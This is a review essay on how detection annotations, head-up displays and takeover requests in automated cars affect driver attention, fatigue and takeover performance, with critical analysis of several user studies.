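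For a supervising driver, the bigger problem is that a steady display can hide uncertainty in the car's detections. Colley and colleagues argued that rapid switching between labels lets people see this uncertainty. If the screen keeps a box around a pedestrian for a second after the driving software has lost them, the driver sees a detection that the car no longer has. It is safer to stabilise the list of objects that the driving software uses and draw the display from that list. In a modular car, at least, the software then still takes the pedestrian into account while the box is shown. If the software is only extrapolating someone's position, a designer could also let the outline fade slowly. This probably attracts less attention than an abrupt disappearance, and a driver who looks at it can still tell that the car hasn't detected the person recently.

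### What sudden changes do to attention

People see little detail in their peripheral vision, but they readily notice when something appears or starts to move there. Such a change can draw their eyes before they have decided whether it matters. This is useful when a child runs into the road, but any flickering box on a display can draw a driver's eyes in the same way.

Changing annotations on a centre screen draw the driver's eyes away from the road. In the unfiltered example with independent misses, annotations appear or disappear about 860 times a minute. If 1 in 100 of these changes draws a one-second glance, the driver looks away for almost 9 seconds of every minute. Drivers would probably learn to ignore the screen instead, and would then miss important changes too.

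Flickering marks on the windscreen appear where the driver is looking for hazards. *The Commingled Division of Visual Attention* attributes the risk of missing sudden threats specifically to changes in the graphics, and compares it to the distraction of talking on a mobile phone. By that reasoning, a steady outline would do less harm than one that keeps switching on and off.

Even an ordinary head-up display draws drivers' eyes. *Head-Up Displays and Distraction Potential* (Russell, Radlbeck and colleagues, 2023), a report for NHTSA, describes a study in which 48 people drove a car manually on public roads. Each person drove three laps of about 30 minutes, using a different display on each lap.

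| Display | Average angle below the driver's line of sight | Share of time spent looking at it during ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|
| Head-up display | 4° | 11% |
| Phone on the windscreen | 14° | 7.8% |
| Instrument panel | 29° | 5.8% |

When an experimenter asked for the speed or direction of travel, drivers needed to look at the head-up display for less time than at the other displays. But they also looked at it more when nobody had asked them anything. Over a whole lap, 11% would amount to 3.3 minutes, compared with 1.7 minutes for the instrument panel. Russell and colleagues acknowledge that the head-up display may have been new to many participants, and some of the interest could wear off. But it showed only simple items such as the speed, direction and outside temperature, and boxes that jump around would probably attract more glances.

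The drivers then followed a pickup truck onto a closed test track. Most of them had to find and report the eighth character on their display, a task designed to hold their attention, while the others just drove. During the search, the truck dropped a cardboard box onto the road. Drivers with the head-up display reacted no faster than those with the other displays, and many drivers in every display group failed to notice the box. Those who were just driving reacted faster. The test was deliberately severe, since the box had low contrast and drivers rarely do such a task on a motorway. It still shows that drivers absorbed in a display can miss a hazard even when the display is close to their line of sight.

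Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016) report a more reassuring result in *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*. Their participants worked on visual tasks of different lengths and then saw a road scene that was either dangerous or harmless. Task length did not affect how often or how quickly they detected imminent hazards. The researchers conclude that an imminent hazard straight ahead captures attention automatically. However, these participants had finished their task when they saw the hazard, whereas the drivers on the test track were still reading. Together, the two results suggest that a flickering mark is dangerous mainly while the driver is looking at it.

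### Limits on glances

NHTSA's voluntary guidelines on driver distraction recommend that drivers be able to complete a task on an in-car device with glances of no more than two seconds each and no more than 12 seconds in total. These limits suit tasks that have a beginning and an end, such as entering a destination. Watching a display of the surroundings probably doesn't count as such a task, because it supports driving and continues for the whole journey.

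The limits would also miss most of the harm from flicker. A driver who looks at the centre screen for one second at a time stays within the two-second limit. At 9 seconds a minute, these glances would add up to more than 12 seconds in less than a minute and a half, but the 12-second limit applies to the total for a task, and here there is no task. The head-up display tested by Russell and colleagues also met the two-second limit, although drivers spent nearly twice as large a share of the time looking at it as at the instrument panel.

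Windscreen displays are even harder to assess this way. *Isolating the effect of off-road glance duration* notes that existing guidelines are based on research into glances away from the road, and calls for new and more sensitive tests of head-up displays. In *Perceptual and Safety Aspects of Augmented Reality Head-Up Displays in Cars*, Hansols, Hermann and Brunnström tested navigation graphics in a Volvo on public roads. They found that drivers kept their eyes on the road more often when the graphics were part of the road scene than with a conventional head-up display. This is an advantage only if drivers were watching the traffic and not the graphics, which researchers could check by testing what drivers had noticed.

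### Three days of flickering icons

Jansen and colleagues studied what happens when people repeatedly see imperfect marks. Fifty people in the United States watched online videos of rides through Ulm and imagined they were passengers in a car that needed no supervision. They watched one eight-minute ride each morning and evening for three days. Neural networks produced the icons and the colours on people, vehicles and traffic signs, much as in the 2022 experiment by Colley and colleagues.

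After the rides, 25 of the 50 participants left comments. Ten criticised wrong or unreliable marks, such as a statue marked as a person. Nine complained about too many colours or too much flashing. One found the constant flickering of the icons very distracting and reported headaches. Another wrote that the icon "changed too much on a single pedestrian" and said they could never be sure whether the pedestrian was crossing. A supervising driver in this position would have to watch the pedestrian instead, which is safe but makes the icon useless.

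The ratings were more favourable than the comments. Average trust rose from 3.43 to 3.92 out of 5 between the first and third days (p < 0.001), and perceived safety rose from 0.94 to 1.60 on a scale from −3 to 3 (p = 0.002). Ratings of mental workload and situation awareness did not change significantly. Jansen and colleagues conclude that people can see a car's uncertainty over several days without becoming overloaded.

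The experiment can't support that conclusion for flicker. Everyone saw the unstable marks on every ride, so there is no comparison with the same rides shown with steady marks or none. The unchanged workload ratings mean only that the effort stayed about the same over three days. Everyone also saw the videos in the same order, so the effect of familiarity can't be separated from differences between the videos. Trust may have risen simply because six rides had ended without an accident.

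Some participants wanted the icons removed, and one suggested highlighting all pedestrians but adding a special mark only for those who were actually crossing. Jansen and colleagues object that people still need to see the car's uncertainty, even if they would prefer not to. For supervising drivers, this objection is convincing if the flicker reflects uncertainty in the driving software. It could not do so in this experiment or the one from 2022, because separate networks produced the marks. Using fewer special marks still has merit, since a pedestrian who stands still would have one steady colour instead of an icon that changes whenever the prediction does.

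### Changes that carry information

Correct changes to a display can also distract people. *Designing HMIs for Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (Aghaei, 2022), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, tested a new display for Level 2 cars. The display combined a map with a view of the detected traffic, status icons, a progress bar and a text panel that counted down the metres to the next takeover request. Twenty students imagined supervising the car while they watched 45-second clips of traffic on one screen and the display on a tablet beside it. Each also used a simpler display with a view of the traffic and a takeover icon.

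Participants rated the new display as significantly more distracting (p = 0.021). Eight of them said it contained too much information, and three found it hard to keep track of the metres. It also didn't improve their awareness of the traffic. Their answers to 12 of the 13 questions about the surroundings didn't differ significantly between the two displays. They did worse with the new display on the question about the number of vehicles crossing an intersection (p = 0.042), but with 13 comparisons, one such result could easily be chance.

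The new display did make the takeover request clear. Only one participant missed it, compared with 13 with the simpler display. Aghaei's results therefore aren't a reason to remove the warning, but designers could well remove the progress bar, since several participants overlooked it or considered it unnecessary. They could also replace the running count of metres with a few distinct steps, so that the text changed only when the driver needed to do something new.

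Movement is less of a problem when it matches what is happening on the road. *Augmented Reality Pedestrian Collision Warning* (Kim, 2017) presents a windscreen warning that casts an artificial shadow from an approaching pedestrian onto the road in front of the car. The shadow moves with the pedestrian and lies where the pedestrian's path will cross the car's. In tests in a driving simulator and a parking lot, the warning guided drivers' attention better than existing pedestrian warnings and improved their situation awareness. The participants were driving the car themselves, so a supervising driver might respond differently. The design also depends on correct detection, because a jittering shadow would suggest movements the pedestrian isn't making.

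*Naturalism*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology (Pijnenburg, 2017), compared still and moving marks. Eighteen students watched three five-minute films of driving as if they were supervising a Level 2 car. Stripes on either side of the view showed the automated steering was working, and a dot showed the speed control was working. When one of these marks disappeared, the students had to respond as quickly as they could.

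They took 1.08 seconds on average with marks that never moved. They took 0.79 seconds when the stripes bent with the road and the dot moved with the distance to the car ahead, and 0.85 seconds when the marks lay directly on the lane and followed it in depth. The differences were significant overall (p = 0.01), but no single pair of designs differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. All six false alarms occurred with the marks that lay on the lane, and one person made three of them. Movement that followed the road did not slow people down and may have helped them, though the sample is too small for a firm conclusion.

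In Pijnenburg's display, a disappearing mark always meant that part of the automation had stopped working. If boxes vanish several times a second for no reason, a disappearance can't serve as a warning. Designers who want drivers to notice when the car stops detecting a pedestrian need to make sure that marks rarely vanish at other times.

### Fatigue and the decline of vigilance

A distracting annotation briefly takes the driver's attention, while fatigue builds up over the drive and can slow reactions even when little on the display is changing. Fatigue can come from overload, if the driver constantly has to decide whether a change matters, or from underload, if the drive is monotonous. Vigilance, the ability to keep noticing rare events over a long period, can decline even in someone who isn't sleepy.

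Supervising an automated car requires this kind of vigilance. For *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton had 22 people sit in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watch for vehicles that had stopped dangerously at intersections. The share of hazards they detected fell by more than 30%, and their reactions slowed. They also rated the task as demanding and stressful, which contradicts the common idea that supervisors miss things only because they have too little to do.

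In a follow-up study with the same length of drive, 60 participants had to tell cars that had stopped safely from cars that intruded into their lane. Their accuracy fell by 7% to 21%, according to the trade publication Electronics360. Greenlee told the radio station KTTZ that the results showed that the high demands on attention caused the decline. In Rice University's *warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019), DeLucia connects the findings with earlier research in which people were bad at monitoring for occasional hazards.

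If the demands of the task cause the decline, unstable marks should make it worse, because they add decisions to a task that is already tiring. A steady mark that made a badly stopped car easier to recognise might slow the decline. Both are inferences, because the simulated car had no display of detected objects and all the effort came from watching the traffic.

Pijnenburg's results point in the same direction as the simulator studies but are much weaker evidence. None of the 35 responses in the first film took more than two seconds, compared with 3 of 36 in the second and 4 of 35 in the third. This looks like declining vigilance after only 15 minutes of watching, with short breaks for questionnaires. But the increase consists of seven slow responses, and the design did not fully balance the order of films and displays.

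One proposed remedy is to show supervisors where the car is about to go, so they can spot mistakes before they happen. In an online experiment, 394 drivers in Australia saw photographs of traffic with the car's planned path drawn on the road, and decided whether a human had to intervene. They were right 87% of the time. Adding boxes to show which road users the car had recognised made no significant difference. Every photograph included the path, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would have done without it. Because it used still photographs, it also couldn't test whether the path would keep a tired driver attentive after 40 minutes, or how distracting the path would be if it wavered from one frame to the next.

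No published experiment seems to have varied how often the marks on a driving display flicker or update and then measured fatigue. The closest evidence is the complaints about the icons in Ulm, including the report of headaches. Jansen and colleagues did not measure fatigue but recommend that future studies do so, although they were mainly concerned about people tiring of the questionnaires. In the earlier experiment with a film of Ulm, people rated their mental effort only slightly higher with flickering colours than with no colours, but that ride lasted three and a half minutes. Unstable marks could plausibly tire drivers, but it is not known how unstable the marks would have to be or how long drivers would have to watch them.

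An experiment could settle this by showing one recorded drive on three displays: one with steady marks, one with the same marks but realistic gaps and jitter, and one with no marks. Supervising drivers would watch for hazards that the car had missed, rate their fatigue and perform a detection-response task. Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues used this kind of task on real roads and recorded response times over eight consecutive periods in four production cars with Level 2 systems. If flicker causes fatigue, responses should slow more over the drive with the unstable marks than with the steady ones. If the steady display is calm enough to add to the monotony, responses could slow more with the steady marks instead. The drives would have to be much longer than the eight-minute rides in Ulm, since Greenlee and colleagues observed the decline over 40 minutes.

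## Taking over from the automation and what displays change

Drivers take back control either because the car issues a takeover request or because they notice that it is about to make a mistake. Requests are typical of Level 3. The UN rules for that level require the car to monitor whether the driver is still able to take over, and to start a minimum-risk manoeuvre if the driver doesn't respond to a request (Schömig, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2022, *PADA-AD Test*).

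A supervised car can also issue a takeover request, but not for an obstacle it has failed to detect, such as a pallet. In this kind of silent failure, the driver has to notice both the obstacle and the car's lack of response.

The second part can use up much of the available time. With hard braking at 8 m/s², a car travelling at 110 km/h (30.56 m/s) needs

30.56² ÷ (2 × 8) ≈ 58 m

to stop. A driver who sees the pallet 150 metres ahead must therefore start braking within

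(150 − 58) ÷ 30.56 ≈ 3.0 s.

Even a car that has detected the pallet might not brake immediately. If it normally slows at 4 m/s², it starts braking 117 metres before an obstacle, which is 1.1 seconds after the driver sees the pallet. Until then, the driver can't tell from the car's motion whether it will stop. A driver who waits to see whether it brakes has only 1.9 seconds left. If the display doesn't mark the pallet, the driver could suspect sooner that the car hasn't detected it.

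### The steps of a takeover and how to measure them

Schömig and colleagues divide the response to a takeover request into perception, awareness, decision and action, and note that these steps can overlap. The same steps apply to a silent failure, except that the driver has to perceive the problem without a request.

| Step | The driver approaching the pallet | Possible measures |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Sees the pallet | Time until the first glance at the road; time until the first response |
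| Understanding | Realises that the car is not going to brake | Questions about the scene; time until the first glance in a mirror |
| Deciding | Chooses between braking and changing lanes | Type of first response; whether the chosen lane was free |
| Acting | Brakes or steers | Hardest braking, sideways acceleration, minimum time to collision, steadiness in the lane afterwards, crashes |

Reaction times from different experiments are hard to compare because researchers count different things as a response. Schömig and colleagues count braking once the pedal passes 10% of its travel and steering once the wheel turns more than 2 degrees. Other researchers require a turn of 10 degrees or only ask people to press a button.

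Reaction times also depend on when measurement starts. If the car issues a takeover request, researchers can measure from the request. In a silent failure, they might measure from when the pallet becomes visible or from when the car should have begun to brake. These two moments are 1.1 seconds apart in the example, which is more than the largest difference in reaction time between displays in the experiments below.

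How well a driver brakes and steers depends partly on how early they respond. A driver who brakes one second after seeing the pallet can stop in time at 3.9 m/s², but one who waits two seconds must brake at 5.3 m/s². The minimum time to collision during the manoeuvre measures how close the driver came to a crash. Schömig and colleagues count anything under one second as a near-collision. Crashes matter most, but small experiments often produce too few to compare displays.

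### When a fast response is a bad one

Schömig and colleagues designed a simulator test in which the same quick reaction does not work every time. The car drives itself along a three-lane motorway at 100 km/h while the driver searches for slightly larger circles on a screen low in the centre console. In eight of the twelve takeovers, an obstacle appears eight seconds ahead at the moment of the takeover request. In the other four, the driver doesn't need to change lanes.

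In some scenarios, another car is approaching in the lane the driver needs, and it may start 20 metres behind, travelling at 113 km/h. If the driver swerves two seconds after the takeover request, the other car is only about 13 metres behind and still 13 km/h faster. The driver should brake first and let it pass, which takes longer but is safer.

The researchers also tried giving drivers 5.5 seconds instead of eight. Drivers responded faster and more forcefully, so the shorter version would have looked better on reaction time alone. But the situations became more critical, and the researchers, suspecting that drivers no longer had time to understand them, kept the eight-second version.

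A display can also improve decisions without making them faster. In another simulator experiment, 52 people in a Level 3 car did a memory task on the dashboard. A truck ahead suddenly stopped, and the car requested a takeover five seconds before it would have hit the truck. A second vehicle, hidden from the driver, stood beyond the truck in either the left or the right lane. Stopping was dangerous because another car was following, so the driver had to choose the free lane.

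One group of 13 people saw only a warning icon. Three other groups saw a simple picture of the surrounding traffic that included the hidden vehicle. The picture appeared on the instrument panel, where people were doing the memory task on the dashboard, or in a large area in the centre. Everyone made four takeovers with flat graphics and four with stereoscopic 3D, which shows each eye a slightly different image.

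People first braked or steered after 1.75 seconds on average, and neither the type of request (p = 0.45) nor the stereoscopic image (p = 0.88) made a significant difference. But they made significantly more safe takeovers when the picture appeared on the instrument panel or at the place of the memory task than when they saw the icon. Stereoscopic 3D also raised the average number of safe takeovers from 2.73 to 2.98 out of 4 (p = 0.039). Drivers who picked a lane at random would be expected to make 2. Reaction times alone would not have shown either improvement. Overall, people made unsafe choices in 119 of 416 takeovers, many of them despite responding in time.

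Drivers looked at the road later when the picture was on the instrument panel than when they saw only the icon. One of four eye-based measures suggested slightly higher mental load with stereoscopic 3D, while the other three showed no difference. The large picture in the centre was not significantly better than the icon, and drivers tended to glance at it only briefly before looking at the road.

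### How much a takeover request should say

The picture of the traffic showed drivers the one fact they needed and could not see. More detail may help less when it describes things that are already visible. Colley, Gruler and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles*, tested this online with 225 people, 25 in each of nine groups. They watched a one-minute video of an automated motorway ride that ended at roadworks. In eight groups, a takeover request appeared 11 seconds before the end. It contained one of four amounts of information, either on the display alone or with speech as well:

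- only the need to take over, with a countdown;
- the reason as well, such as "Roadwork ahead";
- a display of the distance, the speed limit and nearby vehicles;
- the same display with relevant objects, such as traffic signs, highlighted in the scene.

The researchers showed the ninth group no request, to represent a silent failure. Participants answered four questions about the scene rather than taking over. The questions were how many people were at the roadworks, what the speed limit was, whether their car had passed a truck, and what colour the vehicle ahead was.

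| Information | Correct answers out of 4, display only | Correct answers out of 4, display and speech |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 1.72 | – |
| Need to take over | 1.16 | 1.12 |
| Reason added | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| Distance, speed limit and nearby vehicles | 1.72 | 1.40 |
| Highlighted objects added | 1.72 | 1.84 |

The amount of information affected the scores overall (p = 0.001), but people with the most detailed visual request scored no better than those without any request. They did rate their own situation awareness higher, at 22.5 compared with 16.0.

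Some of the better scores came from displays that gave the answer. Only 2 of 25 people knew the speed limit when the visual request gave the reason alone, compared with 16 of 25 when it also showed the limit. Only 37 of the 225 participants correctly counted the people at the roadworks, and no version of the request significantly improved their accuracy. Each question had equal weight, although in a real takeover noticing these people would matter more than remembering the colour of the car ahead.

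Colley and colleagues conclude that telling people they need to take over is enough. This fits their finding that people considered all the requests similarly useful, but not that people given only this message had some of the lowest scores. They also write that adding speech significantly reduced how much people knew. However, the averages across the four levels differ by only 0.05 correct answers, and they report no significant effect of speech on the score in the results section.

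The simulator experiment with the hidden vehicle is better evidence for choosing what to put in a takeover request, because people had to use the information to steer. Its result need not conflict with the online study's, because a picture of a hidden vehicle can show the driver which lane is safe, while highlighting a road sign the driver can already see may have no effect.

Useful information can come at the wrong time during a takeover. *Effects of Presentation Form and Presentation Timing in AR-HUD Takeover Displays* (Chen, Li and Chen, 2026) compared takeover requests that showed everything at once with requests in three stages. The staged requests showed the instruction to take over first, the reason after 1.5 seconds and a recommended manoeuvre after 3 seconds. The simulated windscreen graphics were either static or animated. The animated versions had pulsing icons, text that changed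 colour and a flowing line for the recommended path.

The analysis covered 21 drivers aged 20 to 30, who watched videos of a broken-down vehicle and roadworks without taking over. In the seven seconds after the request, they fixated on the takeover information an average of 3.2 times with the staged version and 6.5 times when everything appeared at once. The fixations were also shorter on average, at 0.21 seconds instead of 0.27. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 0.7 seconds of looking at the information with the staged version and 1.7 seconds with the other. The drivers also rated the staged version as more usable (78 against 70 out of 100, p = 0.008).

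The researchers point out that people may have looked less because there was less to see at first. Staging also delays the advice. Drivers in the hidden-vehicle experiment braked or steered after 1.75 seconds on average, so many would have acted before a recommendation appeared at 3 seconds. Staging might help drivers with plenty of time, but an urgent warning should probably show the safe direction immediately.

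People fixated on moving graphics for longer, at 0.25 seconds per fixation compared with 0.22 for still graphics (p = 0.015), but did not look at them sooner overall. With still graphics, staging cut the time to the first look from 1.48 to 0.28 seconds. With moving graphics, the time was about 0.9 seconds with or without staging. A still warning that appears by itself therefore seems better than a busy one, at least for drawing the first glance. However, a fast first glance is useful only if the driver then looks at the road, and Chen and colleagues cite a study by Smith and colleagues in which some drivers kept looking at windscreen graphics during an emergency instead of at the hazard.

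### Taking over without a request

When the automation fails without warning, watching the road may not be enough. Victor and colleagues ran test-track experiments with 106 drivers (*Automation Expectation Mismatch*, 2018). Reminders to supervise kept drivers' eyes on the road, but some still did not avoid an obstacle. A driver can look directly at an obstacle and expect the car to handle it. A display for such a driver would have to show that the car was not responding, which a reminder to look ahead does not do.

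*Exploring the impact of display types of information about autonomous driving* (Zhou, Luo and Kaner, 2025) comes closer to testing how displays affect unprompted takeovers. In the study, 18 young drivers watched eight-second dashcam clips on a monitor and pressed a key or clicked a mouse when they thought they needed to take over. The researchers don't describe any takeover request, and they measured reaction time from the first visible sign of danger. Two-thirds of the clips contained no hazard.

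The clips included one of three simulated head-up displays. The simplest showed a mostly static drawing of the lanes and the driver's own car. The second showed a moving rendered scene that also included other road users. The third used augmented reality to mark lanes and other road users on the road itself. After each takeover, people answered six questions about what they had seen, where the danger was and what to do next.

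The table gives the average reaction time and the share of correct answers, calculated from the separate averages for men and women. Six people contributed to each combination.

| Scene and hazard | Simple drawing | Rendered scene | Augmented reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple: a vehicle runs a red light | 0.67 s, 67% | 1.36 s, 57% | 0.90 s, 93% |
| Medium: the vehicle ahead hits another | 0.97 s, 71% | 1.73 s, 59% | 0.77 s, 80% |
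| Complex: a vehicle drifts over from the right lane | 0.78 s, 64% | 0.74 s, 24% | 0.60 s, 84% |

In the complex scene, people shown the rendering pressed the key about as quickly as those shown the simple drawing, but answered far fewer questions correctly. They noticed that something was wrong without knowing much about it. On the road, they might brake for a vehicle they could easily have avoided, or steer towards another one.

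The rendered scene also drew more attention in the medium-complexity clips without hazards. In eight seconds, people's eyes stopped on it eight times, compared with about three times for each other display, and they looked at it for a total of 2.2 seconds. This might explain why people responded slowly to the medium-complexity hazard. A display that shows more of the surroundings can slow an unprompted takeover if drivers watch it instead of the traffic.

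Zhou and colleagues' reaction times don't support their claim that augmented reality produced better takeovers at every level of complexity, with the greatest advantage in complex scenes. In the simple scene, drivers reacted faster on average with the simple drawing than with augmented reality. With the rendered scene, they reacted 0.96 seconds slower than with augmented reality at medium complexity, but only 0.14 seconds slower at high complexity. The article reports only one significant difference between individual displays, which is between these two at medium complexity, and the abstract gives a p-value of 0.09 for the slower takeovers, which would not be significant. The evidence for augmented reality is stronger on the questions, where it did significantly better overall than the other two displays.

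The participants expected hazards and responded by pressing a key rather than by steering or braking. The researchers also drew the graphics onto finished recordings and describe no case in which a display left out the dangerous vehicle. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how well people notice hazards in traffic than of how well they notice that the car has missed one.

### Complexity, age and time

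The experiments differ so much in what people had to do that their reaction times and ratings cannot settle which display is best.

| Experiment | People analysed | Time after the request | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schömig and colleagues | 20 in each of two experiments | 8 s or 5.5 s | Steered and braked |
| Hidden vehicle | 52 | 5 s | Steered and braked |
| Colley and colleagues | 225 | 11 s, with one group receiving no request | Watched and answered questions |
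| Chen and colleagues | 21 | 7 s | Watched and gave ratings |
| Zhou and colleagues | 18 | No request | Pressed a key or clicked a mouse |

Scene complexity may affect takeovers, but the evidence is mixed. Colley and colleagues cite earlier work in which complex scenes made takeovers worse, while the drivers tested by Zhou and colleagues responded fastest in the complex scene. Zhou and colleagues used only one hazard at each level of complexity, so the difference may come from the hazards themselves. A vehicle drifting into the driver's lane may be easier to recognise as a threat than one running a red light. To separate the effect of complexity from that of the hazard, researchers would need to test several hazards at each level, or the same hazard in simple and complex traffic.

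None of the experiments in the table reports results by age group, so age cannot be used to explain the conflicts between displays. Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, compared age groups, but with only one display. Their participants used a Level 3 simulator while watching videos or reading news and sending messages. Five seconds before a motorway exit, or at a point with no event ahead, the car prompted them to press a takeover button. Middle-aged drivers (36 to 60) responded more slowly than younger and older drivers. The researchers had usable data from only 27 of 42 people and do not report how many remained in each age group, so this unexpected pattern needs confirmation.

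Wan and colleagues also tested whether eye movements before the request predict the response. They combined pupil size and the durations of fixations and of the jumps between them into a score. People with higher scores tended to press the button sooner. Together with information about the driver and the situation, the score helped a computer model sort reaction times into the correct category in 82% of test cases. But the test set was only a fifth of the 108 trials, or about 22, so the model got roughly 18 right. Several competing models got 14 right. The score was also measured while people were busy with a video or messages, and the researchers did not check it against answers to questions about the traffic.

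A car might still use such measurements to give a distracted driver an earlier takeover request. For supervising drivers, the score would first have to distinguish someone who is only watching the road from someone who has also understood that the car is about to fail. Wan and colleagues stress that a quick button press doesn't guarantee safe control afterwards.

The time available explains some of the differences better than age does. Schömig and colleagues showed that drivers respond faster when the deadline is shorter. According to Colley and colleagues, Damböck and Bengler found that drivers made fewer errors with eight seconds than with four or six. A detailed display may therefore help with eight seconds but distract with four. Among the experiments above, only Schömig and colleagues tested the same display with different deadlines, using mirror lights that warned of traffic behind.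 With eight seconds, these lights shortened takeover times only when there was such traffic, and they did not improve the quality of the takeover.

### Continuous marks or a message at the event

A message shown when the event occurs requires no attention from the driver beforehand. Continuous annotations may require glances throughout the drive, but they can help the driver follow what is happening before a takeover becomes necessary.

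Some evidence suggests that giving drivers information before a takeover request helps them take over. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, described by Colley and colleagues, a strip of lights showed planned manoeuvres and hazards during automated driving. Drivers took over better and directed their gaze better with this strip than with one that showed only the takeover request. However, Colley and colleagues worry that the moving lights could distract drivers.

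They also summarise a study by Köhn and colleagues, who interrupted people's other tasks every 30 seconds to show them the road ahead. The interruptions helped people react faster to takeover requests and feel more aware of the situation, but increased their cognitive load. Supervising drivers should already be watching the road, so they have less to gain from such interruptions. Kunze's heartbeat display, which showed uncertainty continuously, likewise gave fallback drivers a larger safety margin but required more effort and many glances at the instrument panel.

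These studies vary how much information drivers get, so the benefit may come from the content of the information as well as its timing. To isolate timing, researchers would have to show the same marks on the same objects, either throughout the drive or only from the takeover request onward. They would also have to include drives without a takeover, because a continuous display might improve drivers' response to one event while making them miss others.

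When the automation fails silently, no message appears, so only information already on the display can help, such as marks on other vehicles or the car's planned path running straight through the pallet. But the driver has to notice a missing mark or a wrong path, and the slow responses to the rendered scene in Zhou and colleagues' experiment suggest that searching for such clues could take time.

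Reliable takeover requests could make silent failures more dangerous. If a car has requested a takeover at ten sets of roadworks, its driver may assume that no request at the eleventh means the car can handle them. Continuous marks could have the same effect if they are almost always right. A useful experiment would give supervising drivers continuous marks, event messages, both or neither, and expose each group to some failures that the car detects and some that it does not. It would have to count needless takeovers as well as crashes and reaction times, because a driver who brakes for every unmarked object would catch every silent failure.
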